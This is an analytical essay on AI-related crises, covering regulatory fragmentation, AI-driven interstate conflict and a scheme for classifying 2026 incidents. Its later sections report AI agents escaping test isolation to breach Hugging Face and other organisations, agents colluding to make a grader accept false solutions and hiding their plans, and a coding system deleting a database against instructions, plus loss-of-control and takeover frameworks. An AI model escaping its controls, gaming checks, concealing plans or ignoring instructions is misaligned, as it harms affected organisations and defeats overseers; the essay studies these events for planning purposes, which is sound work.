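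A developer could probably avoid this conflict by adjusting the ranking and clearly telling employers that it had done so. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company may avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims. The notice would have to be prominent, and Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy And Preemption Of State AI* (2026) warns that a line in the terms of service may not be enough. The proposal isn't binding, and Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, finds no meaningful argument in it for freeing companies from state AI laws.

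Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court ruled, with one based mainly on giving people notice. The FTC objects to the revised version too in its July proposal, so the dispute could return.

A harder case would be one in which a company can't act differently in each country. For example, hospitals in two countries might rely on one AI model running on the same servers, and attackers might gain access to it. One government could order the developer to shut the model down at once, while the other forbids a shutdown because patients depend on it. No notice to customers would satisfy both governments, and the company would have only hours to choose which order to follow.

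### Moving to the laxest place

A strict rule can also fail because developers move the regulated work elsewhere. The strict government then loses investment and relaxes its rule, and other governments do the same to avoid losing investment themselves. Moving the work is easy when it is done on computers, since a developer can rent machines abroad without moving its staff. According to Lau and colleagues, the US Commerce Department issued a rule in November to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres. Those developers were avoiding export controls, but developers could avoid safety rules in the same way.

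Governments can make it harder for companies to avoid their rules by moving abroad if they regulate where models are sold instead of where they are trained. A company that trains its model in a lax country must still follow the EU's AI Act to sell it in Europe. If it earns €1 billion a year there and compliance costs €200 million, it has little reason to leave the European market. This approach is weaker for models that a company uses only internally and for models whose files anyone can download.

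There is some evidence that governments are relaxing their rules. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), describes a European shift from safety towards competitiveness under pressure from industry and fear of an American reaction. It also describes how Britain's government promised AI regulation but then concentrated on attracting US investment. Neither example shows that developers had moved, and a government may relax a rule because the rule was bad.

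### Incidents that cross borders

In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. An AI incident that spread as fast could be over before a developer had to report it under New York's 72-hour rule. California shortens its limit to 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Even then, the reports go to state offices with no routine role in foreign affairs.

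Chatham House points out that private companies hold most of the information about AI capabilities and failures, and that governments can't coordinate against threats they can't see. The government that learns of an incident first may order a shutdown without explaining why. Others hear about it from the news, suspect their rival is hiding something, and keep their own systems running. If the fault is in a model they also use, the delay lets the damage continue. The US–China dialogue on AI might help, and so would agreed criteria for when one government must alert another. Inspection will be harder to agree on because, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, China can't accept outside access to confidential models and training processes.

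### Is fragmentation a crisis or a condition?

Regulatory fragmentation is arguably not a crisis in its own right. Differing rules can exist for decades, and in Mayntz's scheme they would be an initial condition, like a bank's reliance on uninsured deposits. Chatham House similarly treats governance gaps as slow stresses that become part of a wider crisis when they combine with a fast trigger, such as a technical failure or an attack.

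A planner can test the objection by asking whether the emergency would have happened under uniform rules. A fast-spreading cyberattack would have, so fragmentation only makes the response worse. Developers usually move to places with lax rules too slowly for this to count as a crisis. But the two orders about the hospital model create a separate emergency. The attack comes first, but the developer could have handled it by obeying either order alone.

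A court ruling can suddenly turn a long-standing difference between legal systems into an urgent problem, as happened in data protection. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement that more than 5,000 companies used to transfer personal data to the United States, because US surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. The ruling took effect immediately, and companies hurried to find another legal basis. Most continued to transfer data under standard contracts, so even a sudden legal conflict may not become a crisis if a workaround exists.

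The objection is therefore mostly right. Planners should record fragmentation as a condition that worsens other crises, and treat it as a separate class only when incompatible rules or orders create the emergency. That makes it the narrowest of the four example classes, and the Colorado dispute wouldn't qualify.

### Diversity as experiment and insurance

Differences between jurisdictions' rules can also be useful. The American judge Louis Brandeis argued in 1932 that a state could try out a policy without risk to the rest of the country. Colorado's first AI law can be seen as such an experiment, which other states could study before copying. But they will learn little if nobody compares the results or if states rewrite their laws before the laws have had any effect.

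Different rules also protect against a mistake by any one government, but only when one government's success is enough. Suppose five regulators independently examine a model, and each has a 50 percent chance of finding a dangerous flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. That figure would be lower if the regulators used the same tests, because they would tend to miss the same flaws. Diversity hurts when one government's failure is enough to cause harm. If five governments each have a 90 percent chance of stopping a developer in their territory from publishing a dangerous model that anyone could then copy, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or only 59 percent.

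Industry groups emphasise the cost. An economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state laws would save the US government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. A federal floor would keep part of the benefit of state experiments, since states could still try stricter rules, but it would also keep much of the patchwork that companies want to remove.

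### How a crisis can bring rules together

The opposite could also happen. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding global rules for AI are close to impossible at present, but that a crisis could make them possible by making inaction more damaging. In their account, a visible disaster convinces governments that they share a problem. People who can bypass the usual vetoes briefly gain authority and act through existing institutions. The new rules last if enough governments and companies benefit from them, but the opportunity to create them ends once attention moves on.

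The international response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 is the main example of successful cooperation. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, so their governments had similar reasons to cooperate. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and legal powers to act. The crisis led to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, and to Basel III, a set of international capital rules for banks. Poorer countries had little say in these rules, although the crisis had harmed them too.

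The WannaCry cyberattack led to much less change. It disrupted over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. A researcher stopped it by registering a domain name. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but Chatham House found that little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready.

COVID-19 did far more damage, with an estimated 19.2 to 36.3 million excess deaths, but produced few lasting international institutions or rules. Governments disputed the origin of the virus, competed for vaccines and followed very different policies at home. The World Health Organization could advise them but couldn't enforce its advice.

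Chatham House concludes that the 2008 response worked because it met four conditions at once: the harm was similar for all the major powers, capable institutions already existed, the cause was clear, and authority was concentrated. These conditions are plausible, but Chatham House drew them from the same three cases they are meant to explain. It also chose the cases to differ from each other, so they can't show how often a crisis leads to common rules.

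An AI crisis might not meet the conditions for countries to adopt common rules. If a model made in one country caused damage in another, the harm would be unequal and the cause probably disputed, as with COVID-19. A failure that hit banks everywhere would be more likely to lead to common rules, because financial regulators already know each other and have procedures. A scenario that starts with a major AI accident should therefore have at least two continuations, one in which rules converge and one in which each government closes its market to other countries' AI systems.

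Preparation could make convergence more likely. Negotiators agreed in 2016 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, partly because they already had a draft from years earlier. Chatham House recommends preparing similar agreements for AI, along with emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions. These powers would speed up a response but could also help an insider seize control, which is a good reason for the judicial limits and transparency that Chatham House insists on.

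### Indicators of fragmentation

The number of proposed laws is a poor indicator. The same trade group counted 1,134 AI bills in US states in 2025, of which 131 became law, and many of those may be compatible. Enacted laws matter more, partly because they make it harder to return to a single standard. "The longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", the lawyer Andy Jung said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). The following signs are more specific:

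- A court or regulator orders something that another forbids, and both orders take effect within days. This is the clearest sign of contradictory duties, unless the company can satisfy each order in a different territory.
- A company withdraws a product from one place and blames a rule. Planners should check whether competitors stayed, since the company may have had commercial reasons.
- Developers covered by a new rule move their training abroad, while similar developers outside its scope do not. If both groups move, cheap electricity is a likelier explanation.
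- A government weakens a safety rule and cites a rival's laxer one.
- Ministers learn of a serious incident from the press, or two governments publish incompatible accounts of its cause.

Evidence against fragmentation includes regulators accepting each other's audits, using the same incident form or holding joint exercises. A joint declaration of principles is much weaker evidence, because governments can sign one without changing any of their rules.

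## Conflict between states

Governments can live with each other's AI rules for decades, but they may not tolerate a rival whose AI threatens to make it much stronger. Even then, war destroys part of what the two sides want, so both would do better to divide it peacefully in line with their chances of winning. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives three reasons why rational leaders could fail to reach such a deal: they have private information, they can't commit to a deal while power is shifting, or the prize can't be divided.

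### Fearon's bargaining model

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as control of a region that makes most of the world's AI chips. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would suffer losses worth 0.1 whoever wins. Fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than war. The width of this range, 0.2, equals the two sides' combined losses, so the range of acceptable settlements is wider when war would be more destructive.

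Private information can eliminate the range of settlements that both states would accept. Suppose B has secretly built an AI system for breaking into military networks and therefore puts A's chance of winning at 0.3, while A still believes it is 0.6. A will refuse anything below 0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5, and B will offer no more than 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. B could settle the disagreement by demonstrating its system, but A would then fix the weaknesses that the system exploits. If B only claims to have the system, A has no reason to believe it, since B would make the same claim without one.

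In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the model to a war between people and AI systems. Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about who is likely to win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought with such weapons before. Both reasons also apply to a war between two states. A third reason, that humans and AI systems may analyse information very differently, applies less to states.

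Even if A and B know everything about each other, a deal can fail if B is about to become stronger. Suppose both expect an AI advance next year to cut A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.3, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Next year B could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting, so it would accept no deal that gives A more than 0.4. A can get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 by fighting now. B might promise today to leave A with 0.55 next year, which both would prefer to war, but B would gain by breaking that promise once it is stronger, so A attacks now.

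In general, A attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than the combined costs of war. Here the fall is 0.3 and the costs are 0.2. If the advance cut A's chance only to 0.45, A could still hope for 0.55 next year and would not need to fight.

This result assumes that B can't compensate A before the shift. If B could give A money, territory or equipment that B couldn't later take back, a transfer worth 0.1 plus the best later terms would just match what A expects from war. B could hand over up to 0.3 and do no worse than by fighting today. The example also assumes that A can win before the advance arrives and that victory would stop it.

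A's estimate of 0.3 is a forecast, so a war could start over an advance that would never have happened. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, uses Fearon's argument to claim that a race to superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly through the commitment problem. The claim is most plausible if leaders expect the change to be large and sudden, because a slow advance would give them more chances to adjust the terms.

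A deal could also fail because the prize cannot be divided. In the first example A would accept between 0.5 and 0.7, but if the prize is indivisible, A can get only 0 or 1. Fearon gave this cause the least weight, because states can usually add a payment or a concession on another issue. They could also draw lots, with a 60 percent chance for A, and avoid the costs of war, but the loser would have to honour the draw, which is again a commitment problem. Lasting military supremacy through AI looks indivisible because only one state can have it, but states can divide chips and computing power, or agree that nobody will seek supremacy.

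Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If that is right, a planner can use Fearon's model to help choose a remedy but not to predict when a war will start.

### Escalation that nobody chose

In Fearon's account, leaders fight because they prefer war to the deals they can get. States could also reach war through steps that neither side meant to lead there. Suppose state A's drones automatically surround any ship that comes near an undersea cable. State B's naval software treats a surrounded ship as under attack and jams the drones. A's software treats jamming as the start of an assault and fires on the jammer. The designers on both sides thought their rules were defensive, and the exchange could be over before an officer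 had checked any of it. Trading algorithms produced the flash crash of 2010 in a similar way.

According to the stability–instability paradox, which Glenn Snyder set out in 1961, two states that can destroy each other with nuclear weapons will avoid all-out war but feel freer to fight at lower levels. Johnson (2024) compares two versions of this idea in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*. In the red-line model, small clashes carry a negligible risk of nuclear war. In the brinkmanship model, the risk never disappears, and leaders deliberately raise it to win concessions. Johnson favours the brinkmanship model and expects AI to add to the danger by speeding up combat and reducing human control.

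AI could also improve early warning and give leaders a clearer picture of an attack. Johnson replies with the political scientist Robert Jervis's analogy that better brakes don't make it safer to play chicken with cars, because the drivers go faster to be just as intimidating. For illustration, if each crisis has a 2 percent chance of turning nuclear, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If AI halved the risk per crisis but made leaders willing to enter three times as many, the chance would rise to 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent.

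It is uncertain whether leaders would behave like this. No nuclear powers have fought each other with AI-enabled weapons, and research on the paradox has relied heavily on the US-Soviet and India-Pakistan rivalries. Johnson uses two fictional clashes over Taiwan, which can expose weak assumptions but can't measure risk.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that states deter each other from seeking supremacy through AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that made a bid for superintelligence would endanger its rivals, since it might lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. The rivals would therefore watch for such a project and disrupt it, starting with covert cyberattacks on model training and going as far as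 physical strikes on data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not try. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

In Fearon's terms, sabotage is a cheaper way than war to stop a shift in power. Suppose that A and B always share the gains from peace equally, so that A gets 0.6 under today's balance and 0.3 after B's advance. Sabotage costs A 0.05 and, if it works, preserves today's balance. With a success rate of *s*, it is worth

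0.6*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*) − 0.05

to A, which is more than the 0.5 from war only if *s* is above about 0.83. This assumes that B doesn't retaliate and that A discovers a failure too late to fight instead. It also assumes that one attack is enough, although B could rebuild and A would then have to attack again.

One objection is that states may not know when to act. A better training method is easier to hide than a data centre, so a rival could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. The proposal calls for transparency into data centres, but this would reveal more about the buildings than about the training methods. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves class surveilling rival projects and setting escalation thresholds as "wicked" problems, which have no clear technical solution.

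Sabotage could also start the war it is supposed to prevent. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an act that everyone would recognise, while sabotage would punish research that the other government may consider legitimate. To reduce this risk, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states communicate their escalation ladders clearly and build data centres far from cities. Distance would save lives, and clear warnings would help if both sides believed them, but neither measure would help a government determine whether an intruder in its computers intended to slow one training run or to disable its air defences next.

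A state that feared sabotage might also hide its work, spread it over many sites or hurry to finish. The proposal's answer is that governments are already in a race that voluntary pauses can't stop, so states would face threats even without the proposal. This is a good argument against relying on goodwill, but it is less persuasive against a verified agreement to limit the largest projects, which would address the same shift in power without requiring anyone to attack.

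### Export controls

The US government has tried to slow China's progress by peaceful means. On 19 November, a rule against renting restricted chips overseas took effect, issued by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026). According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that their equipment will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides China-based companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one. Most shipments of such equipment to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence.

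The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that by the end of 2027 China would rent nearly a third of its advanced computing power abroad and get another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

The rule fits the mechanism of shifting power because it is meant to prevent a change in the balance, not to bargain over the results. It could also create the same problem for China, which would have more reason to act early if it expected to fall further behind. But the timing suggests that domestic politics mattered too. The rule followed the Republican defeat in the midterm elections and allegations of spying involving Nvidia's chief executive, neither of which changed the balance of AI power.

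China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. A week later it extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) puts China's share of primary gallium production at 99 percent. In the model, the two states' ability to hurt each other makes conflict more damaging and widens the range of possible deals. China's restraint may not last, because it has kept the option of retaliating and other parts of the trade truce expire on 10 January.

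Public statements also suggest disagreement about who is ahead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China's own chip industry was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators believed Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. These statements are weak evidence of private information, because both sides have an interest in sounding confident whatever their intelligence services tell them.

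### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island central to the production of AI chips. *China fires verbal warning shot at US over Taiwan* (Noury, 2026) reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, told President Trump in May that a misstep over the island could lead to direct confrontation. In September, China threatened to cancel a summit if Washington approved new arms sales to Taiwan (*China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales*, The Straits Times, 2026). The summit went ahead. A $14 billion arms package was still on hold in November, but *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (Boston 25 News) quotes a Taiwanese defence expert who blames delays in arms deliveries on limited missile production, so those delays don't show that the threat worked.

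According to the same article, China flew about 5,448 fighter sorties towards Taiwan in 2025 and 2,401 in 2026 up to 12 November. The daily average fell from about 15 to fewer than 8. But China also began coast guard patrols off the island's east coast in June, and more of its exercises now rehearse a blockade, so the fall in sorties does not mean that the danger has halved. The stability–instability paradox predicts this kind of pressure short of open warfare, though China could have other reasons to prefer it, such as its lower cost.

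Sovereignty over Taiwan is the best candidate for an indivisible prize, since China calls the island a red line. Access to Taiwan's chips is easier to divide. The US and Chinese governments could in principle trade concessions across issues, but the trade board they agreed to set up in May deals with "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that this leaves out advanced chips, AI, export controls and Taiwan itself, the issues where a side payment might be most useful.

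The dispute over Taiwan is much older than modern AI, so planners should not count every confrontation there as an AI-related crisis. A blockade intended to cut off a rival's supply of AI chips would count, but one prompted by a declaration of independence would not, even if it stopped the same shipments.

### Cyber operations

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, and that a few of the attacks had succeeded. A year later, Bessent claimed that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models, though AsiaOne reports no specific attack or victim. Neither statement proves that a government ordered an attack, and spying is far more common than war.

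Successful spying could make war less likely by correcting a government's false beliefs about its rival. It is still dangerous because the victim can't easily tell it from preparation for sabotage or an attempt to inflame unrest at home. With AI agents, it is also possible that no government is responsible. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions an Australian statement that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is an American ally, but a similar breach of a Chinese government system during a dispute over Taiwan could look like an attack. The case therefore supports inadvertent escalation as a mechanism, although no escalation followed.

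### The US–China talks

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI, which the American side calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

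Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold could overwhelm officials with minor reports, while a high one could delay a warning needed to prevent a misunderstanding.

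Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes Bessent as saying in November that the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could reduce private information a little, though neither side is likely to reveal its best military systems.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He first referred to "any military decisions" and then to a "major military operation". The drones at the undersea cable would break the broader rule but might comply with the narrower one. AsiaOne mentions no means of checking compliance with either rule.

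None of this solves the commitment problem. At the same summit, Trump rejected any global regulation that might restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Governments can still make a bilateral deal without global regulation, but Fearon's state A would need its rival to promise to limit its own progress. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

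### Indicators and remedies

| Mechanism | Sign that it is under way | How the sign could mislead | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Both governments reject terms they once accepted, and each acts as if it were ahead | Leaders may be bluffing or playing to voters | Joint tests, inspections and controlled demonstrations |
| Shifting power | Officials tie military deadlines to a rival's expected advance, such as the opening of a data centre | An election or budget may explain the same deadline | Limits on the advance, or compensation before it |
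| Indivisible prize | A government refuses every trade and insists on sole control | This may be an opening demand | Shared use, or concessions on other issues |
| Inadvertent escalation | Automated systems respond to each other before anyone gives an order | A government may blame a machine for an attack it ordered | Human approval, built-in delays and a hotline |
| Stability–instability paradox | Small clashes multiply while both sides avoid raising their nuclear alert | Better reporting may reveal clashes that always happened | Rules for encounters and limits on exercises |

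A remedy for one mechanism can make another worse. Inspections help if states A and B disagree about who would win today. But if A doesn't know that B's next AI system will cut A's chance of winning to 0.3, an inspector who reveals this gives A a reason to attack now. Negotiators would therefore need to agree on limits or compensation before inspectors enter the laboratories.

The incident channel has a similar weakness. It could stop a genuine accident from escalating, but a government that had sabotaged a rival's data centre could use it to blame the damage on an escaped AI agent. The victim could ask for the agent's logs and for proof that the other government had shut it down. But a government that had reported a real accident might also refuse, because the logs could reveal what its systems can do.

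## Testing the classes on real events

In 2026, AI agents escaped from their developers' tests, so a government could plausibly blame a rogue agent for its own sabotage. Planners can use these escapes and that year's political disputes to check whether the four example classes work on real events.

### Writing a coding rule

Social scientists call the sorting of cases "coding", and the people who do it "coders". A coding rule states what evidence an event needs before a coder can put it in a class. A useful rule covers the trigger, the process and the outcome, and identifies similar events that belong elsewhere. Every event must also meet the definition of an AI-related crisis.

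| Class | Trigger | Process | Outcome | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider seizure | Someone in a position of trust gains or demands command beyond their authority | They use privileged access to get round people who could refuse or object | Illegitimate control, or a serious attempt at it | Lawful growth of a company; AI systems that act without a human plotter |
| Backlash | A layoff, building project, accident or rumour | People with a grievance organise, and others join them | A strike, blockade, riot or sudden political reversal | Opinions, petitions and ordinary elections |
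| Regulatory fragmentation | A law, order or ruling takes effect | Duties contradict each other, and a company can't separate them by territory | An emergency that uniform rules would have prevented | Differences a company can handle by following the stricter rule |
| Interstate conflict | An AI advance, an attack, or a restriction on chips or other inputs | Bargaining fails, or each state's response provokes another | Coercion or war between states | Crime that no state directed; disputes in which AI is incidental |

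Classifying an event requires evidence of the process that connects its trigger to its outcome. If an insurer replaces 2,000 people with AI and a riot breaks out in the same city a week later, the riot could still have an unrelated cause, such as a football match.

### The technical incidents

In July, OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI describes this as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), some of the test problems were impossible, and around 1,200 agents worked together on ways to make an automated grader accept false solutions. The attack on Hugging Face became part of that effort.

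Other developers had similar trouble on a smaller scale. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* mentions rogue agents at Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government complained that OpenAI took 84 days to report the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers suspected of using AI agents for cyberattacks on South Korean banks*.

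People probably directed the attacks on South Korean banks that came to light on 30 September. A week later, Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported that the attacks had exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. Officials suspected that AI agents were used, but according to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*, the authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks.

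A second Korean case is clearer. Police in Seoul arrested seven people on suspicion of hacking about 90 organisations, stealing 8.2 million records, and threatening to publish the data of 38 victims unless they paid. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* reports the alleged ringleader began using generative AI extensively in August, nearly a year after the hacking started. AI therefore seems to have enlarged a crime that was already under way.

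### Why the social classes don't fit

None of the four rules covers the July breach. Nobody used the agents to take control of OpenAI or a government, and the rule for insider seizure excludes AI systems without a human plotter. The agents weren't workers or residents with a grievance. Uniform regulation would not have prevented the breach unless it had also required better isolation. No state was coercing another. The extortion case doesn't fit either, because the suspects seem to have been ordinary criminals.

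Planners therefore need at least three more classes.

| Class | Trigger | Process | Outcome | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A test or task gives an AI system room to act | The system acts against its operators' intent, and they can't readily stop it | Damage, or access the system should not have | A system that follows a person's harmful instructions; errors that staff can correct at once |
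| Misuse | Someone with a harmful aim gets a suitable AI system | They use it to do more than they could alone, or to do it faster | Theft, sabotage, deception or injury | Insider seizure; coercion by a state |
| Cascading failure | One component fails or goes offline | Systems that depend on it fail, then others that depend on those | Disruption far beyond the first failure | Damage that an attacker or AI agent spreads step by step |

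To apply the last exclusion, a coder can ask whether the damage would keep spreading if the attacker or agent stopped. In the 2010 flash crash, it would have kept spreading because each algorithm was reacting to the others. The Korean bank attacks probably fail this test. Mint reports that the attackers seem to have reached Shinhan Bank's customer data through a third-party system for loan brokers. This shows how banks depend on outside suppliers, but the damage did not spread from bank to bank by itself.

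| Event in 2026 | Four social classes | All seven classes | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | None | Loss of control | How easily staff could have stopped them |
| Test incidents at Anthropic and Meta | None | Loss of control | Whether some were simple mistakes in setting up a test |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | None | Loss of control | What instructions it had |
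| Attacks on South Korean banks | None, unless a state directed them | Misuse | Who attacked, and how much AI contributed |
| Extortion of Korean organisations | None | Misuse | Whether AI made much difference |
| US rule on renting chips abroad, and China's threatened countermeasures | Interstate conflict | Interstate conflict | Whether trade restrictions amount to coercion |
| The FTC's dispute with Colorado | None, because no emergency followed | None | Whether a court will create contradictory duties |
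| Local campaigns against data centres | Backlash, where they force urgent decisions | Backlash | Whether protest or a power shortage stopped construction |
| Mutiny in Niger | None, because AI had no apparent role | None | Whether AI helped either side |

The White House accord is missing because a voluntary agreement is a response to danger, not a crisis. A staff letter would count as backlash only if the signatories also stopped work. No event fits insider seizure, but this is weak evidence about how likely a seizure is, since a plotter would try to keep the early steps secret.

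The extended set fits these events better partly because some of them prompted its new classes, so they aren't a fair test of it. A planner would have to settle the classification rules first and then apply them to later events, and would learn most from any that still fit none of the classes.

### Degrees of loss of control

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) divide control failures into three degrees, because a single label would cover both an agent that enters a health portal and an AI system that wipes out humanity. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They compared these 12 on severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

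Stix and colleagues define a "Deviation" as an event that does limited damage and is fairly easy to contain, and they don't count it as loss of control. One of their examples is a coding system that deleted a company's production database after its user had told it not to change anything. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps at a high cost. In one such scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports until people take the affected systems offline. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects everyone, as human extinction would. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict.

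They put the boundary between Deviation and Bounded at $1.4 billion of damage. In 2011 the US government treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and the higher figure adjusts this for inflation. To plot such different amounts, they converted each cost *x*, in dollars, to a score

100 × log₁₀(*x*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

so that $550 trillion, their figure for extinction, scores 100. The $1.4 billion boundary scores 62.

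Few of the scenarios included much information about persistence, so Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both dimensions. Every point must therefore lie on one diagonal line, so the graph can't show the difference between a brief, expensive failure and a cheap one that nobody can stop. Crisis planners would want to know the difference because they need to arrange compensation and repairs for an expensive failure that has ended, but need engineers for one that is still going on.

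Judged by cost, the July breach would be a Deviation unless it did more than $1.4 billion in damage. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate it, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", Mother Jones reports. These judgements are compatible, since cost measures the damage done and Cotra was concerned about what such agents might do next. Stix and colleagues also accept that some Deviations may be early warnings of worse failures. A planner should record an event's damage and its value as a warning separately.

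*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes warning levels from 0 to 5, based on seven indicators that include deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. At Level 1, the indicators appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 lists widespread incidents in real use, at least three indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The July breach began in a test but harmed a real company, and The Indian Express says the agents tried to keep their plans secret. The breach belongs at Level 4 if one item on the list is enough, but not if all are required. In that case Level 1 doesn't fit either, because the agents left the test environment. The scheme's wording permits both readings of Level 4, and a coding rule should remove this kind of ambiguity before an emergency.

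Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect people to lose control gradually, as AI systems gain influence in many parts of society. Under the definition used here, that process would be a slow condition rather than a crisis until something forced an urgent decision.

### Mechanisms or triggers?

The three technical classes are arguably triggers for the social ones. On this view, an escaped agent is like Silicon Valley Bank's announcement of its loss, which triggered the run. Politicians' reaction to the July breach supports the comparison. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, called the breach a potential catalyst for legislation and wants to require companies to report such failures. The bank attacks could similarly have led to a panic among depositors or a confrontation with North Korea, and planners already have social mechanisms for both.

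Misuse is the class most open to this objection because it identifies a purpose, not a process. Using AI to extort money from hospitals and using it to design a pathogen are both misuse, but they share almost no steps, so the label alone explains very little by Mayntz's standard.

Loss of control is easier to defend as a mechanism, because the outline of the July breach suggests a process that could recur. Developers reward agents for passing a test, and some agents find no legitimate way to pass. While trying alternatives, they find a gap in the barriers around them, the access they gain gives them more to try, and nobody notices in time. Each step also suggests a remedy, such as tests that agents can actually solve, stronger isolation or closer monitoring. But the incidents at Anthropic involved badly configured tests, so they may have begun differently, and it is too early to assume that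 all the developers had the same problem.

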